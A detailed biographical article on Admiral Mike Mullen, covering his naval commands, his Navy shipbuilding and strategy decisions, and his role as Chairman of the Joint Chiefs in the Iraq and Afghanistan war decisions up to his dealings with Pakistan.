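# Admiral Mike Mullen: Naval Career, Chairmanship of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Later Work

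## How did Mullen rise from the Naval Academy to the Navy's senior ranks?

Michael Glenn "Mike" Mullen, born in Los Angeles on 4 October 1946, is a retired United States Navy admiral. He was Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, from July 2005 to September 2007. He was then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, until the end of September 2011, serving under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Since then he has taught and sat on company boards. In October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

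Mullen served in the Navy for a little over 43 years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Admiral Michael Glenn Mullen*, a short biography by the Pentagon's Joint History Office, dates his retirement to one month after he left the chairmanship, while the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Admiral Michael G. Mullen* dates it to 30 September 2011.

### What the three offices do

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the armed services, plus a chairman and a vice chairman. They had six members in Mullen's time, and Congress has since added the chiefs of the National Guard Bureau and the Space Force. They advise the president, the secretary of defense and the National Security Council. The chairman is the principal adviser and must present the range of opinions he has received along with his own advice.

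None of the Joint Chiefs commands forces in operations. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then directly to a combatant commander, the general or admiral who controls all US forces in a region or for a particular function. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Structure*, a 1948 agreement let some of the chiefs act as executive agents for commands in the field, but Congress abolished that authority in 1953. The Chairman may now transmit the president's orders to a combatant commander but cannot give his own. Under the U.S. Code's *Chairman* section, he outranks every other officer but "may not exercise military command" over the Joint Chiefs or any of the armed forces.

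The title "Chief of Naval Operations" is misleading, because combatant commanders direct the Navy's ships and crews in operations. The chief works under a civilian, the Secretary of the Navy, and prepares those forces. The U.S. Code's *Office of the Chief of Naval Operations* section, in the version that applied to Mullen, lists the work of his office as recruiting, organising, supplying, equipping and training the Navy. His main power is over money, people and what the Navy builds, so Mullen's desk jobs matter as much here as his time at sea. The post also qualifies its holder to become chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a job the law limits to people who have been vice chairman, a service chief or a combatant commander, unless the president waives the rule.

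### First ships and the *Noxubee* accident

Mullen entered the Naval Academy at Annapolis as a recruited basketball player and graduated in June 1968 with a degree in systems engineering. According to Mills (2012), *Admiral Michael Mullen*, a magazine profile based on an interview, he was in the bottom third of his class and received 115 demerits in his final year, 35 short of expulsion.

He became a surface warfare officer, specialising in running and fighting ships rather than submarines or aircraft. That October he joined his first ship, the destroyer USS *Collett*, as anti-submarine warfare officer. Seaforces Online's *DDG 144*, an enthusiasts' page that seems to reproduce a longer version of the Joint History Office text, adds that he oversaw the ship's drone helicopter, an uncrewed aircraft that carried torpedoes beyond the range of the destroyer's own weapons. In September 1969 *Collett*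 sailed for six months in the western Pacific. Off Da Nang it shelled targets ashore in support of American and South Vietnamese troops.

His next destroyer, USS *Blandy*, belonged to a squadron nicknamed "The Mod Squad", where the Navy was trying out junior officers in jobs that normally went to more senior ones. Mullen ran the weapons department and then operations, and qualified to command destroyers. In January 1973, aged 26, he took command of USS *Noxubee*, a Second World War gasoline tanker that carried fuel to the fleet and transferred it at sea, with a crew of about 100. Command was a rare opportunity for a lieutenant, but a risky one, because a captain answers for whatever happens to the ship. In a September 2011 lecture to midshipmen, reported in DVIDS's *Mullen* (2011), he said that friends had advised him against it and that many of his contemporaries chose a "quieter path".

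Two months after Mullen took command, the tanker *Noxubee* struck Buoy 11 along the Thimble Shoals Channel, in the lower Chesapeake Bay. His evaluation, written shortly afterwards, blamed his "misjudgment of the ship's characteristics" and his "lack of appreciation for the prevailing tide/current conditions". It attributed the misjudgment to "his youth and lack of experience", a mitigating explanation that could still hurt him when promotion boards were choosing captains.

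The Navy left him in command. The crew later completed two Mediterranean deployments and supported American ships there during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. But Mullen said that his career "took a nosedive" and that recovery took 11 years. He told Mills that the collision raised doubts about whether he could stay in the Navy, and that senior officers "kept that mistake from ending my career". He does not name them in either account. He told the midshipmen that the lesson was that "we are not a zero-defect Navy".

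It is difficult to check how far the accident held Mullen back. The evaluation is documented, but the 11 years are his own count, given almost four decades later, and the official biographies omit the collision. The dates loosely fit his account. Eleven years after hitting the buoy he was at graduate school, and his next command came in June 1985. But that command was a destroyer, which is a commander's post. Mullen reached that rank only in 1983, and the posts he held in between were ordinary steps towards such a command. A lieutenant with a clean record would probably have waited most of a decade too. Mullen's account also comes from an officer who recovered, and officers who had similar accidents but no patrons to help them are less likely to be invited back to Annapolis to lecture on failure.

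### Larger commands

Mullen spent three years on the Academy's staff, where he was responsible for a company of 150 midshipmen and sat on the admissions board. He went back to sea in October 1978 as chief engineer of the cruiser USS *Fox*. He oversaw a fifteen-month overhaul of its propulsion system, and his department won two engineering awards in a row. When *Fox* reached the Persian Gulf during the crisis with revolutionary Iran, he also coordinated air defence for a carrier group. In July 1981 he became executive officer, or second in command, of another cruiser, USS *Sterett*, based in the Philippines.

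Mullen took his second command, the guided missile destroyer USS *Goldsborough*, in June 1985. The ship patrolled the Persian Gulf from November 1986 to January 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. The Pacific Fleet gave him its 1987 Vice Admiral Stockdale Leadership Award for his performance in command afloat. The award is the best independent evidence that his career had recovered after *Noxubee*.

In April 1992 Mullen, by then a captain, took command of USS *Yorktown*, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles to defend against air attack. Such a cruiser also protects other ships, and its captain often runs air defence for a whole force. Mullen did so twice, on drug patrols in the Caribbean and during the interdiction of shipping off Haiti. *Yorktown* also visited the Russian port of Severomorsk and trained with the Romanian and Bulgarian navies, which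 would have been very unlikely five years earlier. Mullen also took women aboard on a temporary basis.

Mullen became a rear admiral, his first flag rank, in April 1996. That August he took command of Cruiser-Destroyer Group Two and the battle group around the aircraft carrier USS *George Washington*. Each ship kept its own captain, while Mullen decided how the carrier, its aircraft and the escorts worked together. The group deployed in October 1997 and was in the Gulf when American and Iraqi forces came close to fighting in December and again in February 1998.

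Mullen described two lessons that stayed with him in an April 2000 talk to engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, published as *The Navy in the 21st Century, Part I* (Mullen, 2001). As a strike came to look likely, he began to doubt that friendly governments in the region would let the United States use their bases for it, whereas ships needed no such permission. This is a predictable conclusion for a naval officer. The second lesson is less self-serving. He had felt "very much alone" until a British carrier arrived, and he valued the political support of an ally who was physically there much more than the extra aircraft.

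From October 2000, as a vice admiral, Mullen commanded the US Second Fleet and NATO's Striking Fleet Atlantic from the command ship USS *Mount Whitney*. Second Fleet mainly prepared forces for deployment by training the Atlantic battle groups, testing new tactics and keeping the groups ready. Mullen could also assemble a joint task force if a regional crisis broke out. His NATO role was to keep the Atlantic sea lanes open.

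### Learning to choose and pay for ships

Mullen entered the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, in January 1983 and received a master's degree in operations research in 1985. The field uses mathematics to help decide questions such as how many missiles a ship needs to stop a given attack, or which of two systems provides more defence for the same money. He wrote his thesis on Aegis, which he said he knew little about when he started, and the Applied Physics Laboratory helped him with the analysis.

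After running a course for junior ship's officers in Newport, Rhode Island, Mullen took his first Washington post in September 1989, in the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. The office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions before the government commits to buying them in quantity, a policy then called "Fly-before-Buy". He spent two years there handling Navy programmes, including the first *Arleigh Burke* destroyers, a new version of the Aegis radar, the *Seawolf* submarine and the Tomahawk cruise missile. He briefed members of Congress and drafted technical assessments for the board that approved major purchases. In November 1991 he completed Harvard Business School's Advanced Management Program, which lasted 11 weeks according to the Joint History Office and six according to some other accounts.

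In February 1994 Mullen took over the division of the Bureau of Naval Personnel that assigns surface officers to ships. The Navy was losing both ships and people after the Cold War. Among other changes, he gave younger officers more chances to command, although commanding a ship as a young officer had nearly ended his own career.

The following year he moved to the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations as head of plans, programmes and requirements for surface warfare. Requirements specify what a future ship must be able to do, which determines most of its cost. He returned to the same part of the staff in May 1998, after his assignment with the *George Washington*, as Director of Surface Warfare, responsible for the Navy's entire case for cruisers and destroyers.

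His April 2000 talk to engineers is the best surviving record of how he thought about that job, and much of it concerns a shortage of ships and money. A 1997 Pentagon review had limited him to 116 surface combatants, but he thought the Navy needed 134 to 138. The ships he had were wearing out because the Navy had answered 84 contingencies in the previous 84 months. Ships without combat system upgrades usually leave service after 14 to 17 years. He wanted about $1 billion to give the five oldest Aegis cruisers, including *Yorktown*, another 20 to 25 years, but told the engineers, "I have not found the money or the support."

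Mullen said that modernisation accounts are the first to suffer when budgets are tight, because a new ship is easier to justify than new electronics for an old one. Buying commercial computer parts had looked like a saving three years earlier, but by 2000 the combat systems in brand-new destroyers were out of date on delivery and the makers of the circuit boards had moved on to other products. He placed his hopes in DD 21, a planned destroyer with a crew of only 95 and guns that could reach 100 miles inland. He insisted that it, like all ships, "must be multimission."

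As Director of Surface Warfare, Mullen was expected to argue for more surface ships, and he urged his audience to write to Congress for them. In August 2001 he took on a harder job as Deputy Chief of Naval Operations for Resources, Requirements and Assessments (N8). He now had to weigh destroyers against aircraft and submarines within one budget, and find programmes to cut so that the savings could pay for newer equipment. Of his posts before 2005, this was the closest to the central work of a Chief of Naval Operations.

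It also involved him in Sea Power 21, the plan that Admiral Vern Clark, then Chief of Naval Operations, issued in June 2002. The main four of its eight parts dealt with striking targets ashore (Sea Strike), extending the fleet's defences over land (Sea Shield), operating from ships instead of foreign bases (Sea Basing) and linking everything in one network (FORCEnet). The Joint History Office calls Mullen "a principal architect" of the plan, which may overstate his role. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Navy Capstone Strategies Concepts 2001 2010*, Clark's staff group drafted most of it, and N81, a division of Mullen's directorate, wrote the part called the Global Concept of Operations.

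That part affected the fleet most directly. The Navy had long built its striking power around aircraft carriers. Under the new concept, amphibious ships carrying Marines would sail with cruisers, destroyers and a submarine as an expeditionary strike group that could operate independently. This gave the Navy more groups it could send out alone, without a matching increase in ships. By the time of the Iraq invasion in 2003, figures from Clark in the U.S. Naval Institute's *US Navy Review* show 12 expeditionary strike groups beside 12 carrier groups, in a fleet of 306 ships. The figures also show the limits of reorganising, because 221 of those ships were under way at once. Mullen had been saying since 2000 that the Navy needed more ships, and as its chief he would propose a fleet of 313.

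### Vice Chief and Naples

Mullen became a four-star admiral and Vice Chief of Naval Operations in August 2003. The Vice Chief has whatever authority the Chief delegates to him, and under the U.S. Code's *Vice Chief of Naval Operations* section his orders have the same effect as the Chief's own. By custom he runs the service from day to day. Mullen also sat on the council that reviews weapons requirements for all the services, and he led the introduction of Clark's Fleet Response Plan. The plan replaced a rigid Cold War timetable for training, maintenance and deployment with a flexible one, so that more ships could sail at short notice in a crisis. The U.S. Navy's *Admiral Mike Mullen* says he held the post until October 2004, which is consistent with the Joint History Office's dates, although some lists end his term that August.

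In October 2004 Mullen moved to Naples to command both US Naval Forces Europe and NATO's Joint Force Command there. The NATO command was broader than any job he had held, and much of it was not naval. It covered 17,000 peacekeeping troops in Kosovo, counterterrorism patrols in the Mediterranean and the start of NATO's mission to train Iraqi forces. He held both posts for well under a year. They were his last operational commands, and on 22 July 2005 he became the 28th Chief of Naval Operations.

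## What did he try to change as head of the Navy, and why was he chosen as Chairman?

Mullen took over the Navy expecting to serve a service chief's usual four years, until 2009. He said in the Miller Center's *Mike Mullen Oral History, interview 1* that he had put a team together early to prepare the Navy for the next president. He left after a little more than two years, so his successor, Admiral Gary Roughead, finished much of what Mullen had begun and changed some of it.

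Mullen issued his first guidance to the Navy on 14 October 2005. Its three priorities were keeping the fleet ready for combat, building a fleet for the future and developing leaders. He thought the future fleet was the biggest challenge. According to a Navy release on DefenceTalk, a military news site, he said that the 2006 budget then before Congress paid for only four ships and that he was not "anxious to stay there". If each ship served for 35 years, buying four a year would eventually shrink the fleet from about 280 ships to 140.

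Readiness increasingly meant helping with wars on land. The Navy was sending rapidly growing numbers of sailors to Iraq and Afghanistan as individuals, to relieve soldiers and Marines. In 2007 its sailors fought on rivers for the first time in 34 years. Swartz and Duggan (2011), in *US Navy Capstone Strategies and Concepts (2001-2010)*, trace the river force to Mullen's predecessor, Vern Clark. They date other measures to Mullen's time, including a revived programme for officers who specialise in foreign regions and a new centre for language and cultural training.

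### The 313-ship plan

In February 2006 the Navy proposed a fleet of 313 ships. It had 281. The Navy's target had moved around for three years, which, as O'Rourke (2006), in *Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans*, told Congress, made it hard for legislators to oversee the budget and for shipbuilders to plan. His figures allow a comparison with the two proposals the Navy had made under Clark:

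| Ship type | 2002–2004 plan | Early-2005 range | 2006 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 12 | 10–11 | 11 |
| Attack submarines | 55 | 37–41 | 48 |
| Cruisers, destroyers and frigates | 104 | 67–92 | 88 |
| Littoral combat ships | 56 | 63–82 | 55 |
| Amphibious ships | 37 | 17–24 | 31 |
| All others | 111 | 66–75 | 80 |
| Total | 375 | 260–325 | 313 |

The littoral combat ship (LCS) is a small, fast warship for coastal waters, designed so that crews could exchange its equipment between missions. Without the 55 LCSs, the target was 258 ships, 23 fewer than the Navy already had. Some of the 55 would only have replaced older vessels, since the plan kept no dedicated minesweepers. But the growth in the total depended entirely on the LCS, and the first ones were still under construction.

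The Navy planned to buy 51 ships from 2007 to 2011, of which 23 were Littoral Combat Ships and 28 were larger. That is 5.6 larger ships a year, but a fleet of 258 needs about 7.4 a year if each serves for 35 years. The Navy intended to buy more later, but O'Rourke found that its 30-year plan would still leave it short of its own targets by 12 attack submarines and, on a 35-year calculation, by 26 cruisers and destroyers.

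The Navy said it could afford the plan if it held down its other spending and built the ships at the cost it had estimated. The Congressional Budget Office, which independently estimates costs for Congress, thought the ships would cost about 34% more. If the office was right, the Navy's planned budget would buy only about three-quarters of them. Mullen also lacked firm support from his superiors. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, declined to endorse the figure of 313 ships and reportedly replied that the Navy's capabilities mattered, not how many ships it had. In its main strategy review that year, the Pentagon promised "a larger fleet" with 11 carrier groups but did not mention the 313 figure.

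The LCS was one of Clark's signature programmes, but Mullen did more than inherit it. He ran the Navy's budget directorate when the programme was taking shape, and in April 2003 he signed the article on the Global Concept of Operations, which included the new ships in its plan for a 375-ship fleet. As Chief he committed the Navy to a single target in which LCSs made up more than a sixth of the fleet, although his figure of 55 was the smallest in any of the proposals that included them. He also made it a personal priority to control the cost of *Virginia*-class attack submarines, so that the Navy could buy two a year instead of one.

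The LCS was in serious trouble within a year. Swartz and Duggan describe "huge, widely-publicized cost overruns & delays" and a drastic restructuring in 2007. The Navy had talked of about $220 million a ship, but the first two cost more than twice that. In April 2007 the Navy cancelled the third because it and the builder, Lockheed Martin, could not agree on a contract that would cap the government's costs. Civilian officials under the Secretary of the Navy ran these contracts, so Mullen did not manage the overruns directly, but he was responsible for the requirement for the ship and for a fleet plan that depended heavily on its success.

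The Navy eventually bought 35 LCSs and retired several of them early. The fleet shrank slightly under Mullen, from 281 ships in 2006 to 279 in 2007, and it still had fewer than 300 in 2025. Roughead kept the goal of 313 ships but treated it as a minimum.

### A new strategy and the "1,000-ship navy"

Mullen announced work on a new maritime strategy in June 2006, four months after the Navy published the fleet size that the strategy might have been expected to justify. Vice Admiral John Morgan, who ran strategy on his staff, later admitted, "We knew we were doing the process in a backwards way." An interim plan that Mullen signed in April 2006 came out about six months too late to have much effect on the budget it was written for.

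Morgan and Admiral John Nathman, who headed Fleet Forces Command, also disagreed about what the Navy was for. Morgan thought that counterterrorism, homeland defence and keeping order at sea needed their own forces, and that the Navy should stop treating them as lesser versions of a big war. Nathman expected competition with powerful rivals to be the main problem after Iraq. Mullen largely adopted Morgan's view, but Nathman's has held up better in at least one respect. By 2010, critics were calling the finished strategy obsolete, partly because China had begun to challenge American dominance in the western Pacific.

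The best-known idea to come out of this work was the "1,000-ship navy", a voluntary network of many countries' navies and coast guards rather than a shipbuilding target. Even a 313-ship American fleet would make up less than a third of it. The partners would share information about what was moving at sea and cooperate against terrorists, weapons smugglers and drug traffickers. Morgan and Rear Admiral Charles Martoglio published an article on the idea in 2005, building on Clark's calls for a maritime version of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches the skies over North America. A related initiative, Global Fleet Stations, sent ships to work with local forces, with trials in the Caribbean and Africa in 2007.

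Swartz and Duggan record objections mainly to the strategy that absorbed this idea, *A Cooperative Strategy for 21st Century Seapower*, which Roughead signed in October 2007. Some critics said its emphasis on cooperation made the United States too dependent on other countries and made it harder to justify American ships. This was awkward because the Navy was asking Congress for 32 more ships. Others found talk of partnership unconvincing while the Senate refused to ratify the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, or saw little threat to the trade that the partners would be protecting. The objection about dependence is persuasive for a major war, in which voluntary partners may choose not to fight, but weaker for smuggling, because much of it takes place in coastal waters that the United States has no right to police.

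According to Swartz and Duggan's history, Roughead built on Mullen's partnerships but abandoned the "1000-ship navy" terminology. This does not support the claim in Wikipedia's article *Michael Mullen* that Roughead "rejected" the concept in favour of a more inclusive one that took in non-governmental organisations and non-allied countries. Even the new name, Global Maritime Partnerships, seems to have come into use before Mullen left. Mullen's 2006 plan had also called for cooperation with "emerging partner nations", so he was not thinking only of allies. However, the public text of that plan did not cover non-governmental organisations, which gives Wikipedia's version some basis on that point. Roughead's clearer changes to the strategy were to strengthen its language on major combat, missile defence and sealift.

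### Why Gates replaced Pace

On 8 June 2007, Robert Gates, who had succeeded Rumsfeld about six months earlier, announced that he would recommend Mullen as the next Chairman. The incumbent, General Peter Pace, had served one two-year term. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Head of Joint Chiefs is out*, Pace was the first chairman since the Johnson administration whom the president did not renominate.

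Gates said he had intended to keep Pace but changed his mind after consulting senators from both parties. He concluded that a hearing would focus "on the past rather than the future" because Pace had been vice chairman and then chairman for the previous six years (Garamone, 2007, *Gates Recommends Mullen to Replace Pace as Chairman*). Asked whether Pace's conduct of the Iraq war had influenced the decision, Gates replied that it had "absolutely nothing" to do with his view of Pace's performance (KPBS, 2007, *Gen. Pace to Step Down as Chairman of Joint Chiefs*).

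The senators' accounts agree with Gates's on the main point. Carl Levin, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, confirmed that he had told Gates members would probably question Pace about the decisions of the previous four years. Lindsey Graham, a Republican on the committee, expected "a trial of all past mistakes in Iraq". Pace was also likely to face questions about his statement in March that allowing gay people to serve would condone immoral behaviour. Officials told The Washington Times (2007) that lukewarm support among key Republicans had also influenced Gates.

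Time magazine was less charitable, arguing that a hard confirmation fight would have been worth having if Gates and Bush had wanted to defend how they had waged the war. John Kerry, a Democratic senator, made much the same complaint. Their criticism is compatible with Gates's explanation, because he could think well of Pace and still not want to spend the summer defending Rumsfeld's decisions, especially when the administration had to report to Congress in September on the "surge" of about 30,000 more troops to Iraq.

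Gates gave more general reasons for choosing Mullen. He called him a "very smart, strategic thinker" who considered the interests of the services as a whole, and said that Pace had recommended him. Mullen was also the longest-serving member of the Joint Chiefs. It probably mattered as much that he was easy to confirm. He had been in Navy posts and in Naples during the years that senators wanted to revisit, and he had a much smaller part than Pace in planning the Iraq war. The Navy's shipbuilding troubles do not seem to have hurt him, although Government Executive's *Adm. Michael G. Mullen* lists a feature on the Navy's "buying bungles" from mid-May, about when Gates first warned Pace.

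Some Democrats complained that Mullen repeated the administration's views on terrorism. Some critics of the new maritime strategy suspected that it was partly meant to help make him Chairman. The dates make this doubtful, because he began the strategy before Gates took office, when Pace could still expect to remain Chairman until 2009. Swartz and Duggan call the appointment unexpected.

### What Mullen told the Senate

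Bush sent Mullen's nomination to the Senate on 28 June, and the Armed Services Committee held his hearing on 31 July. Mullen named three challenges: defending American interests in the Middle East, restoring the strained ground forces, and preparing for risks elsewhere that the country might neglect because of Iraq.

Most of the questions were about the surge. According to NPR's *Hearing Set for Choice to Head Joint Chiefs* (2007), Mullen had been sceptical while the administration was discussing it, but in his written answers he supported the decision and expected a commitment "measured in years, not months". At the hearing he said that commanders now had the forces they needed and that security was "better; not great, but better". Garamone's *Mullen, Cartwright Pledge to Represent Force to Best of Ability* (2007) reported that he also said this would make little difference unless Iraqi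 leaders used the time to reconcile their factions, share oil revenue and settle relations between Baghdad and the provinces. He said their progress "has not been good".

Mullen defended the policy but said it would fail if Iraq's political factions could not make peace. He wanted to wait for the September assessment by General David Petraeus, the commander in Iraq, and Ambassador Ryan Crocker before judging their progress. The Washington Examiner's *Joint Chiefs nominee opposes Iraq pullout but says it's an option* (2007) reported that he saw bringing the troops home "as rapidly as possible" as one option if the factions failed, but warned against doing so at that point. He promised Senator Hillary Clinton that he would keep Congress informed about planning for a withdrawal, in classified sessions if necessary. He also called it a mistake to have disbanded Saddam Hussein's army, which he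 said had created "a recruiting pool for extremist groups", according to WVIA (2007).

His other concern was how long American forces could keep going. He told the senators that they were "stretched", and that repairing equipment and restoring units could not wait until the war ended. He wanted troops, as soon as possible, to spend twice as long at home as on deployment. That would be hard to reconcile with a commitment lasting years, since at that ratio the services need three units for every one in the field.

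The Senate confirmed him on 3 August (Miles, 2007, *Senate Confirms Mullen, Cartwright for Top Military Positions*). He became Chairman on 1 October 2007, while the surge was still under way.

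## What did he advise and decide as Chairman under Bush and Obama?

Mullen took office with two wars under way and too few troops for both. On 11 December 2007, ten weeks into the job, he told Congress that Iraq came first: "In Afghanistan, we do what we can. In Iraq, we do what we must." He described Afghanistan as "by design and necessity, an economy of force operation", meaning that it got what the main effort in Iraq could spare.

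### Iraq first

About 26,000 Americans were then serving in Afghanistan. Mullen reported that violence had risen 27% in a year and that only a third of the mentors needed for the Afghan police were in the field, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript *Security and Stability in Afghanistan* (2009). NATO, which led the mission, needed more helicopters, three more battalions and about 3,000 more trainers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Military chief* (2007) reported that some Democrats took Mullen's remarks as confirming their old complaint that the Iraq war had left the United States unable to do more in Afghanistan.

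His ranking of the wars accurately described Bush's policy. Two reassurances he gave at the same hearing look less sound in hindsight. He said he did not expect "any significant setbacks" in Afghanistan, and he thought American money spent on Pakistan's armed forces had been "a good investment".

By July 2008 he was saying publicly that Afghanistan needed more troops, but that it was too soon to decide whether to take them from Iraq (Carden 2008, *Mullen Discusses Iraq, Afghanistan, Election in Interview*). In September Ike Skelton, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, read the "we do what we can" line back to him and said he disagreed with it. Mullen told the committee he was not convinced the United States was winning in Afghanistan, though he thought it could. Voice of America reported that the commander there wanted 10,000 more troops, while Gates warned against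 leaving Iraq too fast in order to supply them.

In November 2008 the Iraqi parliament approved an agreement that eventually freed the troops by requiring American forces to leave the cities by June 2009 and the country by the end of 2011. Mullen had wanted withdrawal to depend on conditions rather than dates, but said he was comfortable with the agreement. In June 2011 he reportedly recommended keeping about 16,000 troops in Iraq after the deadline. Obama would consider only a much smaller force, and talks with Baghdad failed over legal immunity for the soldiers. The last American troops left that December. When Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, Obama sent troops back. Advocates of a longer stay took this as vindication, though Washington would not have kept any troops there without immunity.

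### The 2009 review of the Afghan war

In late 2008 General David McKiernan, the commander in Afghanistan, asked for 30,000 more troops. Bush offered to leave the decision to Obama, who accepted. In the Miller Center's *Robert Gates Oral History, interview 2*, Gates says that he and Mullen had to press the new president for an answer in February, before the former CIA analyst Bruce Riedel had finished reviewing the whole strategy, because the troops had to arrive before the summer fighting and an August election. Vice President Joe Biden thought the military was trying to pressure Obama into a decision, while Gates attributes the urgency to logistics. But officials who checked the request found that 13,000 of the 30,000 troops could not arrive before the election, so Biden's suspicion had some basis, even if nobody intended to rush the president.

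Obama sent 21,000 more troops, which brought the total to about 68,000, and in March he adopted most of Riedel's plan. The plan called for a fully resourced counterinsurgency, in which soldiers protect the population while the local government tries to win its support. Mullen had recommended McKiernan for the command but came back from a visit with doubts about him. Gates replaced McKiernan with General Stanley McChrystal in June.

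Within weeks of the March decision, Mullen and other commanders were telling Gates they needed still more troops. In July Mullen warned him that McChrystal might ask for 40,000. "I nearly fell off my chair," Gates (2014) wrote in *The Wars of Robert Gates*, a newspaper essay drawn from his memoir, *Duty*. McChrystal's planners had estimated task by task how many troops they needed, and Colonel Brand puts the result at about 43,000.

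At the Senate hearing on his second term, on 15 September, Mullen argued for more troops in Afghanistan. He also said that corruption in the Afghan government was as serious a threat as the Taliban. The strategy he recommended depended on a legitimate government, but when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether even a million soldiers would fail to restore the government's legitimacy, Mullen agreed that they would.

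On 11 November he presented four options to Obama. Woodward (2010), in *Obama's Wars*, a reporter's account built on meeting notes and mostly anonymous interviews, gives them as follows:

| Additional US troops | Purpose | Mullen's position |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | Come closer to a full counterinsurgency | Impossible, because the troops did not exist |
| 40,000 | Protect the main population centres | Recommended |
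| 30,000–35,000 | Send three brigades, ask NATO for a fourth, and decide in December 2010 whether to add another American one | Possible, with more risk in building up local forces |
| 20,000 | Hunt the Taliban and train Afghan forces | Would not achieve the mission |

Mullen's own case for the 40,000 additional troops was largely psychological. "Resolve is a force multiplier," he told the president. He argued that a large commitment would discourage the Taliban, steady the allies and persuade Afghans and Pakistanis that the government in Kabul would survive. This could work only if those audiences expected the Americans to stay, and Obama was looking for a way out. Obama held up a chart showing the force rising to 108,000 and taking six years to return to 68,000, and said he would not agree to that.

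In an earlier meeting, he had also calculated how large a force counterinsurgency doctrine required in Afghanistan. At one soldier or police officer for every 40 to 50 inhabitants, the total was 500,000 to 600,000, counting Afghan forces. McChrystal acknowledged that 40,000 more Americans would not provide all the forces the strategy needed. They could secure selected areas, and the plan then depended on Afghans taking over.

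Obama decided to send 30,000 troops and allowed Gates to add up to 3,000 in exceptional circumstances. The troops were to go in faster than the Pentagon had planned and begin leaving in July 2011. On 29 November, Obama gave his commanders a six-page list of terms and asked Mullen to object then or not at all. Mullen said he fully supported the decision.

### Did the military narrow Obama's choices?

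On 11 November, Obama said, "You have essentially given me one option," because nobody considered the largest and smallest troop figures workable and the middle two differed by a single brigade. Mullen answered that the military had tried to offer a range but believed McChrystal's option was the best. He later said, "I didn't see any other path."

The most damaging part of Woodward's account is Mullen's handling of the 20,000-troop option. Biden wanted a smaller force focused on counterterrorism, meaning raids and strikes on enemy fighters and leaders. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worked out a version with 10,000 special forces troops and 10,000 trainers. Mullen refused to let it leave the Pentagon. "We're not providing that," he told Cartwright, who replied that he was not "in the business of withholding options". Obama received the option only because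 he heard about it and ordered Gates and Mullen to present it.

Mullen had by then tested the troop levels in a war game, Poignant Vision. It was really a four-hour seminar in which he questioned the participants. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, who had once run the Pentagon's war-gaming agency, called the exercise "a good warm-up". Yet Petraeus cited it to Obama as evidence that 20,000 troops would fail, and Obama accepted this at the meeting. Obama later told Woodward that no particular war game had determined his decision.

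Petraeus also argued, independently of the game, that ordinary infantry brigades lacked the intelligence and helicopters for precise raids, so they would sweep through an area, make enemies and leave. Cartwright thought the larger plan would instead tie troops down in a few districts while the Taliban moved freely around them and rested across the open border with Pakistan. The disagreement was reasonable, and the president had a good claim to hear both sides.

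In reply, Gates blames Biden and the White House staff for feeding Obama's distrust. He recalls that Thomas Donilon, the deputy national security adviser, described Mullen and the military as "insubordinate" and "in revolt". Gates backed the 40,000 but offered 30,000 as an alternative, and he points out that Obama's decision largely followed his memo. Pete Mansoor, a retired colonel who had worked for Petraeus, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that the officers "were giving their best military advice". But Gates has conceded part of the charge, telling WILL, a public radio station in Illinois, that senior officers' public statements had left the impression that Obama had no other choice.

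Woodward's sources warrant some caution. Lieutenant General Douglas Lute, the White House coordinator for the war, thought that Mullen had failed to protect the integrity of the process, but Lute was by then in conflict with the Pentagon, and both Gates and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, wanted Obama to remove Lute. Obama also consulted Cartwright privately. The Week's *'The White House's word means nothing!'* treats this as a sign that Obama did not trust Mullen to pass on Cartwright's views accurately, and reports that Gates regretted not advising him against it. A writer in Small Wars Journal blames Mullen, Gates, the national security adviser James Jones and Obama for the narrow choices.

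Even so, Gates's defence does not address the blocked option. Mullen was free to tell Obama that Cartwright's plan was bad, but as Chairman he had a duty to pass on the other chiefs' views. If Woodward's account of the exchange is right, Mullen was wrong to keep the plan from Obama.

### "Obviously, I was wrong"

On 22 August 2021, a week after the Taliban took Kabul, Mullen said of Afghanistan on ABC's *This Week*, "I thought we could turn it around, obviously, I was wrong" (Robertson, *Former Joint Chiefs chair on Afghanistan*). According to The Hill's *Obama's Joint Chiefs chair says US should have gotten out of Afghanistan*, he added that Biden "had it right back then" in concentrating on counterterrorism. He thought the United States could have left sooner after the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011, though not abruptly. He also wanted the military to examine why it too often accepts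 missions it should refuse.

In an interview the next day, he said he and his colleagues had underestimated corruption and how much the Afghan army relied on their presence. American trainers had built an army that needed American aircraft, intelligence, logistics and repairs, and it collapsed when that support ended. He recalled a scandal at Kabul Bank, where insiders stole about $850 million. "We had the goods on them," he said, but the administration "chose not to prosecute". He said he had realised then that reform was going nowhere, but he continued to support the war.

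Few senior officers of the period have spoken so directly. But Mullen had identified the corruption problem himself in 2009, and others had drawn the conclusion at the time. Lute told Obama that November that the plan was "a gamble" because of Pakistan, Afghan corruption, the weakness of the Afghan forces and fading international support.

Whether Biden was right is less clear. Robertson writes that Biden had urged Obama to withdraw troops, but in 2009 Biden was arguing for a smaller increase. Nobody tried his plan, so the surge's failure does not show that his plan would have worked. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) published an assessment that neither approach had much chance of working without a policy on Afghan corruption and on Pakistan's support for the Taliban.

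### Pakistan and the bin Laden raid

Mullen took on much of the Pakistan problem personally. From early in his chairmanship, he worked to build a relationship with General Ashfaq Kayani, Pakistan's army chief, offering support and asking for action against militants in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. He travelled to Pakistan more than two dozen times. He believed the United States had lost the trust of a generation of Pakistani officers by cutting military ties in the 1990s, and that patient personal contact could rebuild it.

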